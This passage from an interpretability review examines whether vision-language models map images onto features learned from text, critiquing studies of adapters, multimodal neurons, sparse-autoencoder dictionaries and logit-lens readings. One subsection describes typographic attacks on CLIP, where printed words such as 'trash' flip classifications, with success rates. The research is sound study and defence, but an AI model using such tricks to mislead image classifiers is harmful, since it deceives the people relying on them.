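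Gröger and colleagues found that most of the convergence seen with measures of overall geometry disappeared after the correction. There was still significant agreement about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. They propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods.

Even the agreement about neighbours depends on how many items are in the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) expanded the original test from 1,024 Wikipedia pairs to a million. With a small, fixed k, the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models became much weaker. In the paper's example, a picture of a car and its caption may both have another car as their nearest neighbour in a small collection. In a very large one, both have closer matches, but the picture's match is a car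 in the same pose, while the caption's match describes the same make of car in any pose.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this expansion also makes the test stricter. The ten nearest neighbours are about the closest 1% of 1,024 items but only the closest 0.001% of a million, so with k fixed at ten, the larger test compares the models at a much finer scale. At least part of the fall in the score comes from this change, so agreement about broad categories may still be stable. But the lower score is evidence against the models sharing fine distinctions, which a vision model and a language model would need to share to represent one particular bridge in the same way.

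*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models still align better with vision models, including among newer models, provided that the captions are clean and informative. It also finds that two models of the same modality align far more closely than a vision model and a language model do.

Theory gives a reason to expect only partial agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training uses pairs of examples that relate the same states of the world. A rotation is a linear map, so something like P would then be enough. But GPT-J was trained without such pairs, by predicting the next token, which the paper describes as a very inefficient way to reach alignment. The paper's own text encoder, with 109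 million parameters, aligned better than language models 660 times larger.

These studies support a limited explanation of LiMBeR. Vision models and language models partly match in which things they represent as similar, mostly at a coarse level, and BEIT's captions were also right at a coarse level. None of them compares individual directions, so the studies cannot show whether a photograph of a horse activates whatever GPT-J uses for the word "horse".

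### Does the adapter do the translating?

If the projection P turned a picture of a horse into something close to the embedding of the word "horse", a later response in GPT-J would reveal little about how GPT-J handles images, because GPT-J would effectively have received a word. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, tested whether P does this, using the BEIT version of LiMBeR with the projection that Merullo and colleagues had already trained. They compare the setup to Molyneux's problem, the question put to John Locke in 1688 of whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. The analogy isn't exact, because P had been trained on millions of captioned pictures before the test.

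For 1,000 COCO images, the researchers replaced each image token with the five nearest words or word pieces in GPT-J's vocabulary and used CLIPScore to rate how well these matched the image. The image tokens scored 19.17 and random vectors 19.22, a difference well within chance, while nouns from human captions scored 27.89. The output of P was therefore no closer to the right words than random vectors were.

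This rules out the simplest kind of translation. The image tokens must still carry meaning, since GPT-J uses them to write relevant captions, but that meaning could lie along directions that finding the nearest word does not reveal. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the translation happens inside GPT-J, but acknowledge that they don't fully understand the structure of these vector spaces.

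In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to classify four kinds of specialised image, in one condition changing only the adapter. They then trained a separate small classifier on the adapter's output to measure how much information about the categories it contained. The scores below are F1 scores from before and after fine-tuning the adapter. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

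| Images | Separate classifier on adapter output | LLaVA-1.5 itself |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.22 |
| Textures | 0.64 → 0.47 | 0.19 → 0.45 |
| Skin diseases | 0.31 → 0.22 | 0.07 → 0.29 |
| Humanitarian crises | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.62 |

Fine-tuning improved LLaVA-1.5 on each task but made the adapter's output less informative about that task. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model identifies the relevant visual attributes, even when frozen, and that fine-tuning only adjusts the adapter to make better use of the language model's abilities.

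The numbers support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Only the adapter changed, so the whole improvement must have come through its output. An adapter could discard some information about leaf diseases and put the rest into a form that the language model can use more easily. A separate classifier, trained from scratch on that output, measures how much information is there but not how easily LLaVA-1.5 can use it. The result does show that an adapter can work well without extracting the most detail, but it doesn't settle how translation is divided between the adapter and the language model. LLaVA-1.5 is also a less strict test than GPT-J because its language model had already trained on images.

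### Neurons that turn image tokens into words

If translation happens inside GPT-J, it should be possible to find the parts responsible. Schwettmann and colleagues looked at neurons, the units in the middle of each feed-forward network. GPT-J has 16,384 in every layer. Each neuron activates on some inputs and adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Researchers had earlier found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same thing in several forms, but CLIP had learned from images and text together.

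To find the relevant neurons, they had the system caption an image and took the first noun, c. They then scored each neuron at the image tokens:

score = Z × ∂y_c/∂Z

Z is the neuron's value before its activation function, and y_c is the score GPT-J gives the noun before turning scores into probabilities. The product roughly estimates the effect of removing the neuron. Templeton and colleagues later used the same kind of estimate for latents.

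Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28. To find out what each neuron contributes to the output, Schwettmann and colleagues took the vector it adds to the residual stream and calculated which vocabulary tokens this vector makes more likely. Unit 2019 in layer 14 is active on the parts of images that show horses and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". A unit in layer 12 is most active on regions containing water and promotes "swimming", "fishes" and "Aqua".

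Examples like these could be exceptions, so the researchers also used CLIPScore to measure how well neurons matched images. About half of the 100 top neurons per image promoted mostly recognisable English words. The best score among these neurons for each image averaged 23.43, compared with 21.74 when images were paired with neurons from other images and 23.62 for GPT-J's own captions. The improvement over mismatched neurons is real but modest. In a separate test on 12 kinds of object, the areas where the neurons were most active overlapped with the object more than those of random neurons from the same layers.

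To test whether the neurons affect the caption, the researchers removed them in order of their score and measured the probability of the noun. Removing 6,400 of them reduced that probability by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. This shows that the scoring method finds neurons that affect the caption. But 6,400 is a large group, about 1.4% of all the neurons in GPT-J's feed-forward networks, and the method chose them because they appeared to influence that particular noun. The test doesn't show whether they affect only that noun or captions in general.

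The experiments also do not show that these neurons meet the definition of cross-modal activation used for latents. The horse neuron is active on pictures of horses and promotes words about horses, but the experiments do not test whether it is active when GPT-J processes text about horses. The neuron could therefore be part of how GPT-J produces the word "horse" without being part of how it represents a horse described in text.

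### What later neuron studies changed

Other researchers looked for such neurons in other models, with different ways of choosing them, and found them in different places.

| Study | Model | Basis for choosing neurons | Where most were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | GPT-J with BEIT | Activation on image tokens and estimated influence on the noun | Layers 5–10 of 28 |
| Pan and colleagues | LLaVA, InstructBLIP | Direct contribution to the noun just before the model writes it | Higher layers |
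| Sato and Takagi | MiniGPT-4 | Change in activation when the object disappears from the image | Middle to late layers |
| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | High activation on both image tokens and text tokens | Higher layers |

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, used a simpler score that needs no gradients. When the model was about to write a noun, they multiplied each neuron's activation at the last token by how much its output vector directly promotes that noun. The neurons they selected were more consistent across images of the same thing than those chosen with Schwettmann and colleagues' method. Among the top 100 neurons for each of five such images, over 20% were common to all five in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP. With the earlier method, the shares were mainly below 10% in LLaVA and below 30% in InstructBLIP.

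Some of their other results follow from how they chose the neurons. A neuron can rank high for "church" only if its output vector promotes "church", so it is unsurprising that its top tokens include "churches" and "Kirche". Their specificity test has a similar problem. In LLaVA, the average score was 2.333 for ten related concepts and 0.014 for ten random ones, but the related concepts were defined as those the neuron promotes most.

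The interventions are more informative. Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun in a LLaVA caption. For "leaves" and "sky", the noun disappeared from the caption. For "tree" and "branches", the output became nonsense. The same noise in five random neurons changed nothing. They then used gradient descent, with a penalty on large changes, to edit the output weights so that the neurons promoted a chosen noun over the original one. After they replaced "bird" with "cat" using one picture, LLaVA also described a bird in a different picture as a cat. Its caption for a river without birds stayed the same.

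These edits show that a few neurons can control which noun appears, but not that the neurons represent what is in the picture. A neuron that helps the model write "bird" in any context, even without an image, would pass the same tests. Trying the edits on text prompts would help distinguish these two kinds of neuron.

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, based their choice of neurons more closely on the image. They used an image-editing method to paint an object out of a photograph, and kept the neurons whose activation on image tokens changed most. They then applied a gradient filter like that of Schwettmann and colleagues. On 90 photographs covering 30 kinds of object, they added noise to the chosen neurons at the image tokens. They measured how often captions stopped mentioning the object those neurons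 were chosen for, and how often captions of photographs of other objects still mentioned those objects.

| Method | Target object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 0.746 | 0.374 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.372 | 0.735 |
| Sato and Takagi | 0.771 | 0.696 |

In a different language model, the method of Schwettmann and colleagues again selected neurons mostly in early layers, and those neurons again had a strong effect on the target noun. But adding noise to them also ruined most captions about other objects. Noise in the neurons for "bear" turned one caption into a long string of the letter R. Adding noise to neurons isn't the same as removing them, but this result makes it more likely that part of the 80% drop in GPT-J came from damage to captioning in general.

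The figure for Pan and colleagues' method is low partly because most of the neurons it selected were in the final layer. Noise added there at an image token can't affect the caption, because no later attention layer carries it to the position where the model writes the next word. The test also favours Sato and Takagi's method, because they used only photographs on which painting out the object worked, and set the thresholds by hand.

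Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, sorted all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA-1.5 by the kind of token that activates them, whereas these earlier studies looked for neurons connected with particular objects. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and kept the 50 examples that activated each neuron most. With activations scaled from 0 to 10, an example counted as visual if more than four image tokens had activations above 2, textual if more than two text tokens had activations above 3, and multimodal if it met both conditions.

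In more than 80% of their examples, 5.5% of neurons were multimodal. By the same standard, 5.4% were visual, 14.2% were textual and 5.7% responded weakly to both. The remaining 69% or so had no clear type. Visual and textual neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in the later ones. Xu and colleagues report similar patterns in another model, InternVL 2.5. The shares depend on the thresholds, but they suggest that clearly multimodal neurons are a small minority.

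Even this 5.5% may overestimate the share of neurons that respond to a thing whether it is shown in an image or described in text. Every example paired an image with a text about it. When LLaVA-1.5 processes the word "doughnuts" after a picture of doughnuts, attention can carry information from the image tokens to that word, so a neuron active on both may be responding to the picture in both cases. Testing this would require presenting the text without the image, as researchers do when they train a text dictionary before applying it to image tokens.

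## Reading image tokens with a dictionary trained on text

Templeton and colleagues used a dictionary trained on text to find individual latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to images. Venhoff and colleagues turned this into a procedure that covers every layer of a model and gives a rate.

### The procedure

1. Choose a language model that has text dictionaries, and connect an image encoder to it with an adapter. Venhoff and colleagues connected CLIP to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it and used Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2b.
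2. Run an image through the model and record the residual stream at every image token after a chosen layer.
3. Encode each recorded vector with the text dictionary for that layer, leaving the dictionary unchanged.
4. Measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the vectors and how many latents are active, and compare both results with those for text.
5. Discard latents that are active on a large share of inputs.
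6. Take the strongest remaining latents across all the image tokens, and ask a judge whether their labels fit the image. The share of images with a fitting label is the matching rate.

Suppose an image produces N vectors v₁ … v_N at some layer, the dictionary reconstructs vᵢ as v̂ᵢ, and it has D latents. The measures in step 4 are

reconstruction error = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − v̂ᵢ‖²

active share = (1/N) Σᵢ (number of latents active on vᵢ) / D

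Papers usually call the active share "sparsity", although a higher value means that the activations are less sparse.

### What the measures can and cannot detect

A low reconstruction error means that some combination of text latents adds up to nearly the same vector as the image token. It doesn't show that they are the right latents, since a dictionary could in principle rebuild the vector for a bridge from latents about contracts and rivers. A high error doesn't rule out a correct response either, because the bridge latent may respond to the bridge while the rest of the vector holds visual detail that text never produces.

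The error also depends on the length of the vectors. Suppose a word token's vector has length 10, an image token's has length 30, and the dictionary misses a fifth of the squared length of each. The errors are 20 and 180, although the dictionary reconstructs both equally well. Fan and colleagues found that image tokens do have much longer vectors than word tokens. Dividing the error by the variance of the vectors would correct for this difference in length.

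Long vectors can also raise the active share. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the desert vector (0, −1) did not activate the bridge latent when its bias was −0.75. A vector three times as long in the same direction, (0, −3), activates it at 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5. An image token can therefore activate many irrelevant latents even if it points in exactly the same direction as a word token. With a TopK dictionary, the number of active latents is always k, so the active share is uninformative.

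Only the matching rate uses the labels. Venhoff and colleagues took the three strongest latents for each image and counted a match if at least one label fitted, even if the other two were wrong. The rate means little without knowing how often labels fit by chance. One image token can produce the match while the other 255 activate nothing relevant. The rate also does not show whether a particular latent responds to most pictures of its subject, which a claim about a bridge latent requires.

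In step 5, Venhoff and colleagues removed latents that were active on more than 5% of their images, or on more than 0.5% of the text from which the labels came. This is a more systematic version of what Templeton and colleagues did with their control image. It excludes latents that respond to nearly everything, but it can also exclude latents that correctly detect common things. People appear in far more than 5% of everyday photographs, so the filter would remove a latent that reliably detected people.

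### Late alignment in Gemma

Venhoff and colleagues measured reconstruction error and active share on 5,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. They measured the matching rate on 1,000 examples, with GPT-4o as the judge. In the early layers, the dictionaries reconstructed image tokens poorly, many latents were active, and few labels fitted. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the language model's own features fully express visual information by that point, and that the image encoder's output is poorly matched to the early layers.

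For comparison, they made a text-only version of each example by writing out the answer, which contained the relevant visual information, followed by the question, and ran it through Gemma. This partly controls for using the base model's dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model, since any accuracy lost to this mismatch should affect text as well as images. They also measured error and active share on the word tokens that accompanied each image, but left these tokens out of the label test because the question often names things in the picture.

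These baselines show roughly how well the method works when the model receives the same information in words. Venhoff and colleagues don't report a matching rate for labels paired with the wrong images or for latents chosen at random, so we don't know how often labels would match by chance. The rise in matching rate from early to late layers is still informative, because a judge that accepted almost any label would have accepted the early ones too. But part of the rise could come from the labels, if latents in later layers more often stand for objects and less often for particular words.

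The model worked well enough for the test to be meaningful. On POPE, a benchmark for detecting whether named objects are present in an image, its F1 score was 75.6, against 75.9 for the original LLaVA. It scored much lower than LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, which requires reasoning about a scene (39.6% against 62.0%).

### Image tokens that carry no image content

Both averages in step 4 include every image token, even the 40% or so that are nearly the same for every picture. Fan and colleagues divide these into "sink" tokens, which receive a lot of attention, and "dead" tokens, which receive little and make up about 30% of all image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the sink tokens changed the average benchmark score only slightly, from 52.7 to 52.8. Removing the dead tokens raised it to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

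Sink tokens could distort the comparison with text. Fan and colleagues found that after the language model's second feed-forward network, some of them point in almost the same direction as the start-of-sequence marker. Venhoff and colleagues excluded that marker from their text baseline, so if Gemma has similar sink tokens among its image tokens, the image average included them but the text average had no equivalent. Reporting the measures separately for tokens that vary between images would avoid this.

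Some of the tokens that do vary are not about objects. For each image token located on a labelled object, Fan and colleagues checked whether the object's label was among the five nearest words in the language model's embeddings. It was for only about 2% of these tokens at the input and around 10% after layer 7. The strongest latents in an image may therefore come from a small number of tokens.

### Training image tokens to fit the dictionary

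Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make the text dictionary usable from the first layer. Their method, VISTA, trains a linear adapter between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model, as Venhoff and colleagues did, but adds the reconstruction error to the training loss:

total loss = caption loss + (1/|M|) Σ_{l in M} (reconstruction error at layer l)

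The caption loss is the usual loss for training an adapter, and M is the set of layers where the second term applies. Kravets and colleagues chose the first five layers because this kept benchmark performance closest to an ordinary adapter's while still giving a good matching rate.

With DINOv2 as the image encoder and Gemma-2-2B-it as the language model, the matching rate more than tripled on average across layers, as judged by Gemini-2.5-flash-lite on 1,000 samples. Image tokens also matched text in reconstruction error and active share from the first layer. The improvement extended beyond photographs. In a further check, the matching rate was 0.63 on images like those used in training and 0.58 on clip art, sketches, paintings and infographics.

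The low reconstruction error after training shows that a linear adapter can produce tokens that a text dictionary reconstructs well and that a frozen language model can still use. It does not show how image tokens normally behave, because the training directly reduced the error. The matching rate is better evidence, since the loss never uses the labels. The adapter could have lowered the error by activating irrelevant latents, but it mostly activated relevant ones, presumably because it also had to support correct captions. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) encode images and text with one shared set of sparse units. They note that sharing units does not guarantee shared meaning, so they add separate losses to match the meanings.

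VISTA therefore shows that image tokens can fit a text dictionary when their training requires it. The versions trained without the added loss can help show whether they also do so in an ordinary multimodal model. Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it reproduced the late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues had found, but LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. At every depth, its image tokens had a high reconstruction error and activated many latents, and the matching rate was low.

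This is good evidence that late alignment is not automatic, but the lack of alignment may be due to the adapter rather than LLaMA. With DINOv2 and an ordinary adapter, LLaMA's accuracy on GQA was 41.0%, below the 43.5% of Gemma-2-2B-it, which is about a quarter of its size. Adding the reconstruction loss raised LLaMA's accuracy to 51.6% and lowered Gemma's slightly, to 42.1%. The ordinary adapter evidently worked poorly with LLaMA, and a better one might have produced some alignment without the extra loss.

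### Is the latent active in the right place?

A label can fit an image even if the latent is active on the wrong part of it. Kravets and colleagues checked for this on 380 images from COCO, using models trained with VISTA. They took the three strongest latents at each layer, kept those whose labels named an object in the image, and tested whether the token where each latent was most active lay inside the box COCO's annotators drew around that object.

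| Image encoder | Gemma-2-2B-it | Gemma-2-9B-it | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

Like DINOv2, I-JEPA learns from images without text. It predicts a representation of hidden regions from visible ones. With Gemma-2-2B-it and CLIP, a latent for cats was often most active away from the cat. The probability that a random token falls inside the box equals the share of the image the box covers, so a rate of 0.201 may be little better than chance.

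Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to training. CLIP's training compares only whole pictures with captions, so it does little to keep information about the cat in the patches that show it, whereas DINOv2's training also covers individual patches. The language model also matters, since CLIP's score more than tripled with the larger Gemma.

DINOv2 is useful for testing a shared concept because it was trained without captions and because researchers can use its tokens to check whether a latent responds to the object itself or to the rest of the scene. A bridge latent that is active on the water around a bridge, for example, may have learned that bridges and water occur together.

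### Removing and replacing objects

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether the text directions affect what the model reports about an image. They selected the tokens inside an object's box and changed each one in the first few layers:

removal: v′ = v − 10d_object

replacement: v′ = v + 10d_new

Here d is the dictionary's decoder direction for the concept. Another language model scored the resulting description of each of 100 images. A description got 0 if the edit failed, 1 if the edit worked but the description gained false details, and 2 if the edit worked without such details. These are the mean scores for Gemma-2-2B-it:

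| Image encoder | Removal, ordinary adapter | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary adapter | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |

Earlier methods, which use dictionaries trained on CLIP's own activations, scored at best 1.06 for removal and 0.99 for replacement. VISTA with DINOv2 improved on these scores by 35% and 47%, but with CLIP it did worse than an ordinary adapter. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor localisation, since changing the tokens inside the box will have little effect if the information about a cat is in tokens outside it.

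Even with DINOv2, removal made the object disappear but added false details to the description in 49 of 100 images. After a cat was removed from a couch, the model described a person sitting there, and in another image it described a fish in place of a bird on a branch. Any large disturbance to the right tokens might make an object disappear from the description, and Kravets and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. Replacement is more convincing because the description has to lose the old object and gain a specific new one, which happened in 87 of 100 images.

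Adding the direction for "dog" to image tokens can make the frozen language model respond as if there were a dog at that place in the scene. Kravets and colleagues present these edits as causal evidence that image tokens occupy the same space as text. But because the experimenters added the direction themselves, the edits don't show that an ordinary photograph of a dog produces the same direction.

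With an ordinary adapter, only 3 of 100 replacements worked for DINOv2, which seems to show that the edits depend on alignment. Token length is another possible explanation. An adapter can reduce a squared error by shortening its token vectors, and adding a vector of fixed size changes a short token more than a long one. VISTA's edits may have worked partly because they were larger relative to the tokens. Scaling each edit to the length of its token would test this.

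### Reading image tokens without a dictionary

Researchers also read image tokens by projecting them onto the model's vocabulary, a method known as the logit lens. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier:

scores = U · v

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses these scores to find the words a model associates with each patch of an image. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the image tokens covering a plate give uninformative words in the early layers and "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. This resembles the late alignment found with dictionaries.

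The resemblance may be partly an artefact. Venhoff and colleagues point out that U is suited to the vectors near the end of the network, so this method can miss information in early layers. Late layers can also be misleading. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the logit lens to layers 26 to 28 and mostly got commas, articles and prepositions. After removing a component associated with text in general, it got words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" for the same patches.

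In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compared image tokens with words in context. They ran about 3 million captions through each language model and stored the vectors for the captions' words at eight depths. For each image token, they found the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five corresponding words described the image patch, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the image. Its judgements agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 examples (Cohen's kappa 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

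| Comparison | Interpretable image tokens |
|---|---|
| Words in context | 68% |
| Word embeddings at the input | 32% |
| Logit lens | 24% |

These are averages over 15 models. Nine of them joined a frozen language model to CLIP, DINOv2 or SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from pairs of images and text. For these nine, the share found with words in context was high at nearly every layer, including the first. The method worked about as well with a linear adapter, and also with DINOv2, so it required neither a complex adapter nor an encoder trained on captions.

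The logit lens can give a different answer from a comparison with words in context. When an image contained the written word "couch", the nearest word in context was "couch", but the logit lens gave "potato". The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix, which converts a vector into a prediction of what comes next, and that prediction may differ from what the token represents. A latent's label comes from the texts that activate it, so it is more like the comparison with words in context.

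### Early layers may be a mismatch of depth

Krojer and colleagues also recorded which layer the nearest text vectors came from. Image tokens entering OLMo-7B from SigLIP were most similar to text vectors from layer 8, not the input. In Qwen2-7B, the nearest text vectors came from layer 16, regardless of the image token's layer. All six ready-made multimodal models they tested showed a similar pattern.

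This suggests another interpretation of Venhoff and colleagues' result, because they encoded image tokens at each layer with the dictionary for that layer. If an image token at layer 1 resembles text at layer 8, the layer 1 dictionary will reconstruct it badly and activate the wrong latents, even though the token already has a recognisable meaning. Researchers could test this in Gemma by encoding early image tokens with dictionaries from later layers.

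Fan and colleagues found related evidence when they trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which image tokens skip the language model's early layers. When image tokens entered at layer 5, the average benchmark score was 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the original. The early layers therefore seem to contribute little to processing image tokens, as we would expect if the adapter had learned to produce vectors that already resemble those of later layers.

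Krojer and colleagues' results also make the LLaMA finding harder to interpret. They found most image tokens interpretable in LLaMA3-8B, a close relative of the model in which Kravets and colleagues found no alignment. But with DINOv2 or SigLIP, the logit lens gave poor results for LLaMA3-8B even in the later layers. So a conclusion about LLaMA depends on the method used to read the tokens as well as on the model. Krojer and colleagues also used a different adapter, a three-layer network trained on much longer captions.

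Their 68% does not measure the share of tokens that activate the right text features. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so an image token could be nearest to the word "clocks" in some caption without activating a latent for clocks. All the stored words came from descriptions of pictures, so even a wrong neighbour is more likely to name something visible. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of text may influence the judgements, and that they have not tested whether these readings predict what a model does.

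### Models that have trained on images

Most of these results come from frozen language models. The six ready-made models had further training on images, and their share of interpretable tokens varied widely. It was 86% in Molmo-7B-D, between 55% and 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, and about a third in two larger models. Further training on images evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's image tokens will resemble text more closely.

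Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, 2026) used text dictionaries on LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B, three open models of this kind. They first fine-tuned each dictionary on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs. The dictionary's directions stayed close to the original ones when they fitted it only to word tokens, but rotated more in early layers when they included image tokens. This is consistent with the poor fit that Venhoff and colleagues found in the early layers of a frozen model.

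Batra and colleagues then used the dictionaries fitted to word tokens to look for latents that had changed direction and responded to visual input. These made up about 5% of the latents for LLaVA-MORE, 20% for PaliGemma 2 and 13% for InternVL3.5-2B. Some clearly affected the models' answers. For example, removing one direction from PaliGemma 2 lowered its accuracy on questions about "right side of" by 31 percentage points, but changed its score on general questions about images by only 0.3. They removed the direction only at word tokens, so the result concerns how the model uses visual information after attention has carried it to those tokens.

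Fine-tuning a dictionary makes it fit the new model better but weakens any claim about features learned from text. Once a latent's direction has changed, its old label may no longer apply, and it may have acquired its response to an image during fine-tuning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) instead trains a new dictionary on image tokens for Gemma-4 E2B, which gives latents suited to images but no labels from text to compare them with. A more direct test of the claim would apply the original text dictionary, unchanged, to such a model's image tokens and report the results beside those for text.

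## Checking that a feature responds to the concept

A bridge latent that is strongly active on a photograph of a bridge may be responding to the bridge, or to a sign with the bridge's name, the water underneath, or something that most photographs have in common. Neither the chosen images for Claude 3 Sonnet nor the matching rates for Gemma rule out all of these alternatives. The table lists the main ones, with a control for each.

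| Other explanation | How it could mislead a test of a bridge latent | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in the image | A sign in the photograph names the bridge | Paint over the writing; show the name alone; write a wrong name on the picture |
| The prompt or the model's reply | The latent is active on the word "bridge" in a question or caption | Measure only image tokens, with no text about the subject before them |
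| Objects that usually appear together | The latent responds to water | Use pictures of water without bridges and of bridges without water |
| A latent that is active on many images | The latent responds to most outdoor scenes | Count its activations on a large sample of other images |
| Selection of the best examples | The 20 strongest images all show bridges, but most of the others don't | Sample from the whole range of activations and hide the values from the labeller |
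| A lenient judge | The judge accepts "large structures" for almost any street | Give the judge the same labels with the wrong images |

### Writing in the image

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, images of spiders, and pictures of the written word "spider". The researchers compared such neurons to one that neuroscientists reported in a human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. A neuron for people in an older image model responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

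CLIP learned from captions, so these neurons are not evidence about features learned from text alone. Goh and colleagues concentrated on the image encoder, so "text" in this study means pictures of words. The finding matters here because, if one neuron responds both to a thing and to its name, writing the name on a picture of something else could make the model misclassify that picture.

To test this, Goh and colleagues printed a short text eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the resulting images with a linear classifier on CLIP's output. They counted a trial as a success when the classifier's first choice changed to the target category.

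| Text on the picture | Target category | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels, and without it the classifier was right 74.2% of the time. The researchers had picked these texts because they seemed likely to work, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. Two of the four texts don't contain the target's name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, links the last one to a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". It also reports that handwritten labels in ordinary photographs can often fool the model.

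These neurons evidently respond to more than an object's appearance. A feature's response to a photograph with writing in it can't show that the model recognised the object. LLaVA and the Gemma system of Venhoff and colleagues both receive images through CLIP, so a text-learned feature in either could respond to a bridge's name on a souvenir mug in the same way as to the bridge.

The simplest control is to paint over the writing and run the picture again. A harder test is to use a photograph of the bridge with "airport" written across it, which should make a latent much less active if it responds mainly to writing. A researcher could also change the image encoder. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes a way to make CLIP less sensitive to writing without retraining it, which improved its robustness by up to 19.6% on a version of ImageNet-100 with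 misleading text. If a latent still responded after this change, writing would be a less likely explanation. It would be harder to interpret a latent that stopped responding, because the adapter had learned to work with the original encoder.

### Words in the prompt or the reply

A multimodal model usually processes words about a picture as well as the picture itself, so a feature may be responding to the words. Venhoff and colleagues therefore left word tokens out of their label test. Image tokens avoid this problem if they come before the question, as *Encoded but Unused* notes they do in most current models. But attention could still carry information to them from earlier text, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a previous turn of the conversation.

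The model's own reply is another source of words, which undermines an experiment in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). The experiment tested whether LLaVA-1.5 uses the same latents for a subject in text and in images. The researchers trained a dictionary on LLaVA's middle-layer activations while it captioned ImageNet pictures. For the text condition, they asked LLaVA a question such as "What is a clock?" without an image. For the image condition, they showed it a picture from the same ImageNet category, asked for a description without mentioning the category's name, and took the latents from LLaVA's response. The top 1% of latents in the two conditions overlapped heavily for nearly every category they examined.

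We should expect overlap, because both sets of latents come from text. If LLaVA describes a clock correctly, its reply will contain words such as "hands" and "numerals", and probably "clock". Latents for clocks should be active on those words regardless of what happened at the image tokens. A model that represented written and photographed clocks along entirely different directions, and converted one into the other only when it was about to write, would show the same overlap. The experiment is evidence that LLaVA can describe pictures and that it represents its descriptions much like other text about the same things.

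Some of the overlap may not be due to the shared subject. Two random selections of 1% of the latents would share about 1% of their members, but a definition of a clock and a description of a teapot would probably share many more, because both are English prose about a household object. Olson and colleagues do not report a comparison between mismatched categories. Their dictionary also came from a captioning task, so the result is little evidence about latents learned from text alone.

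Olson and colleagues call the result a qualitative observation that needs further validation. Recording the latents at the image tokens would give a real comparison between images and text. Another useful control would be to give LLaVA its own description without the picture. If the overlap stayed the same, the words alone would explain it.

### Objects that appear together

Photographs of bridges usually contain water, and texts about bridges often mention it, so a latent that responds to water in both would pass many tests for a bridge latent. It helps to check where in the image the latent is active, as Kravets and colleagues did with boxes around objects. But a box around a bridge contains some water too, and with CLIP, information about the bridge may end up outside the box.

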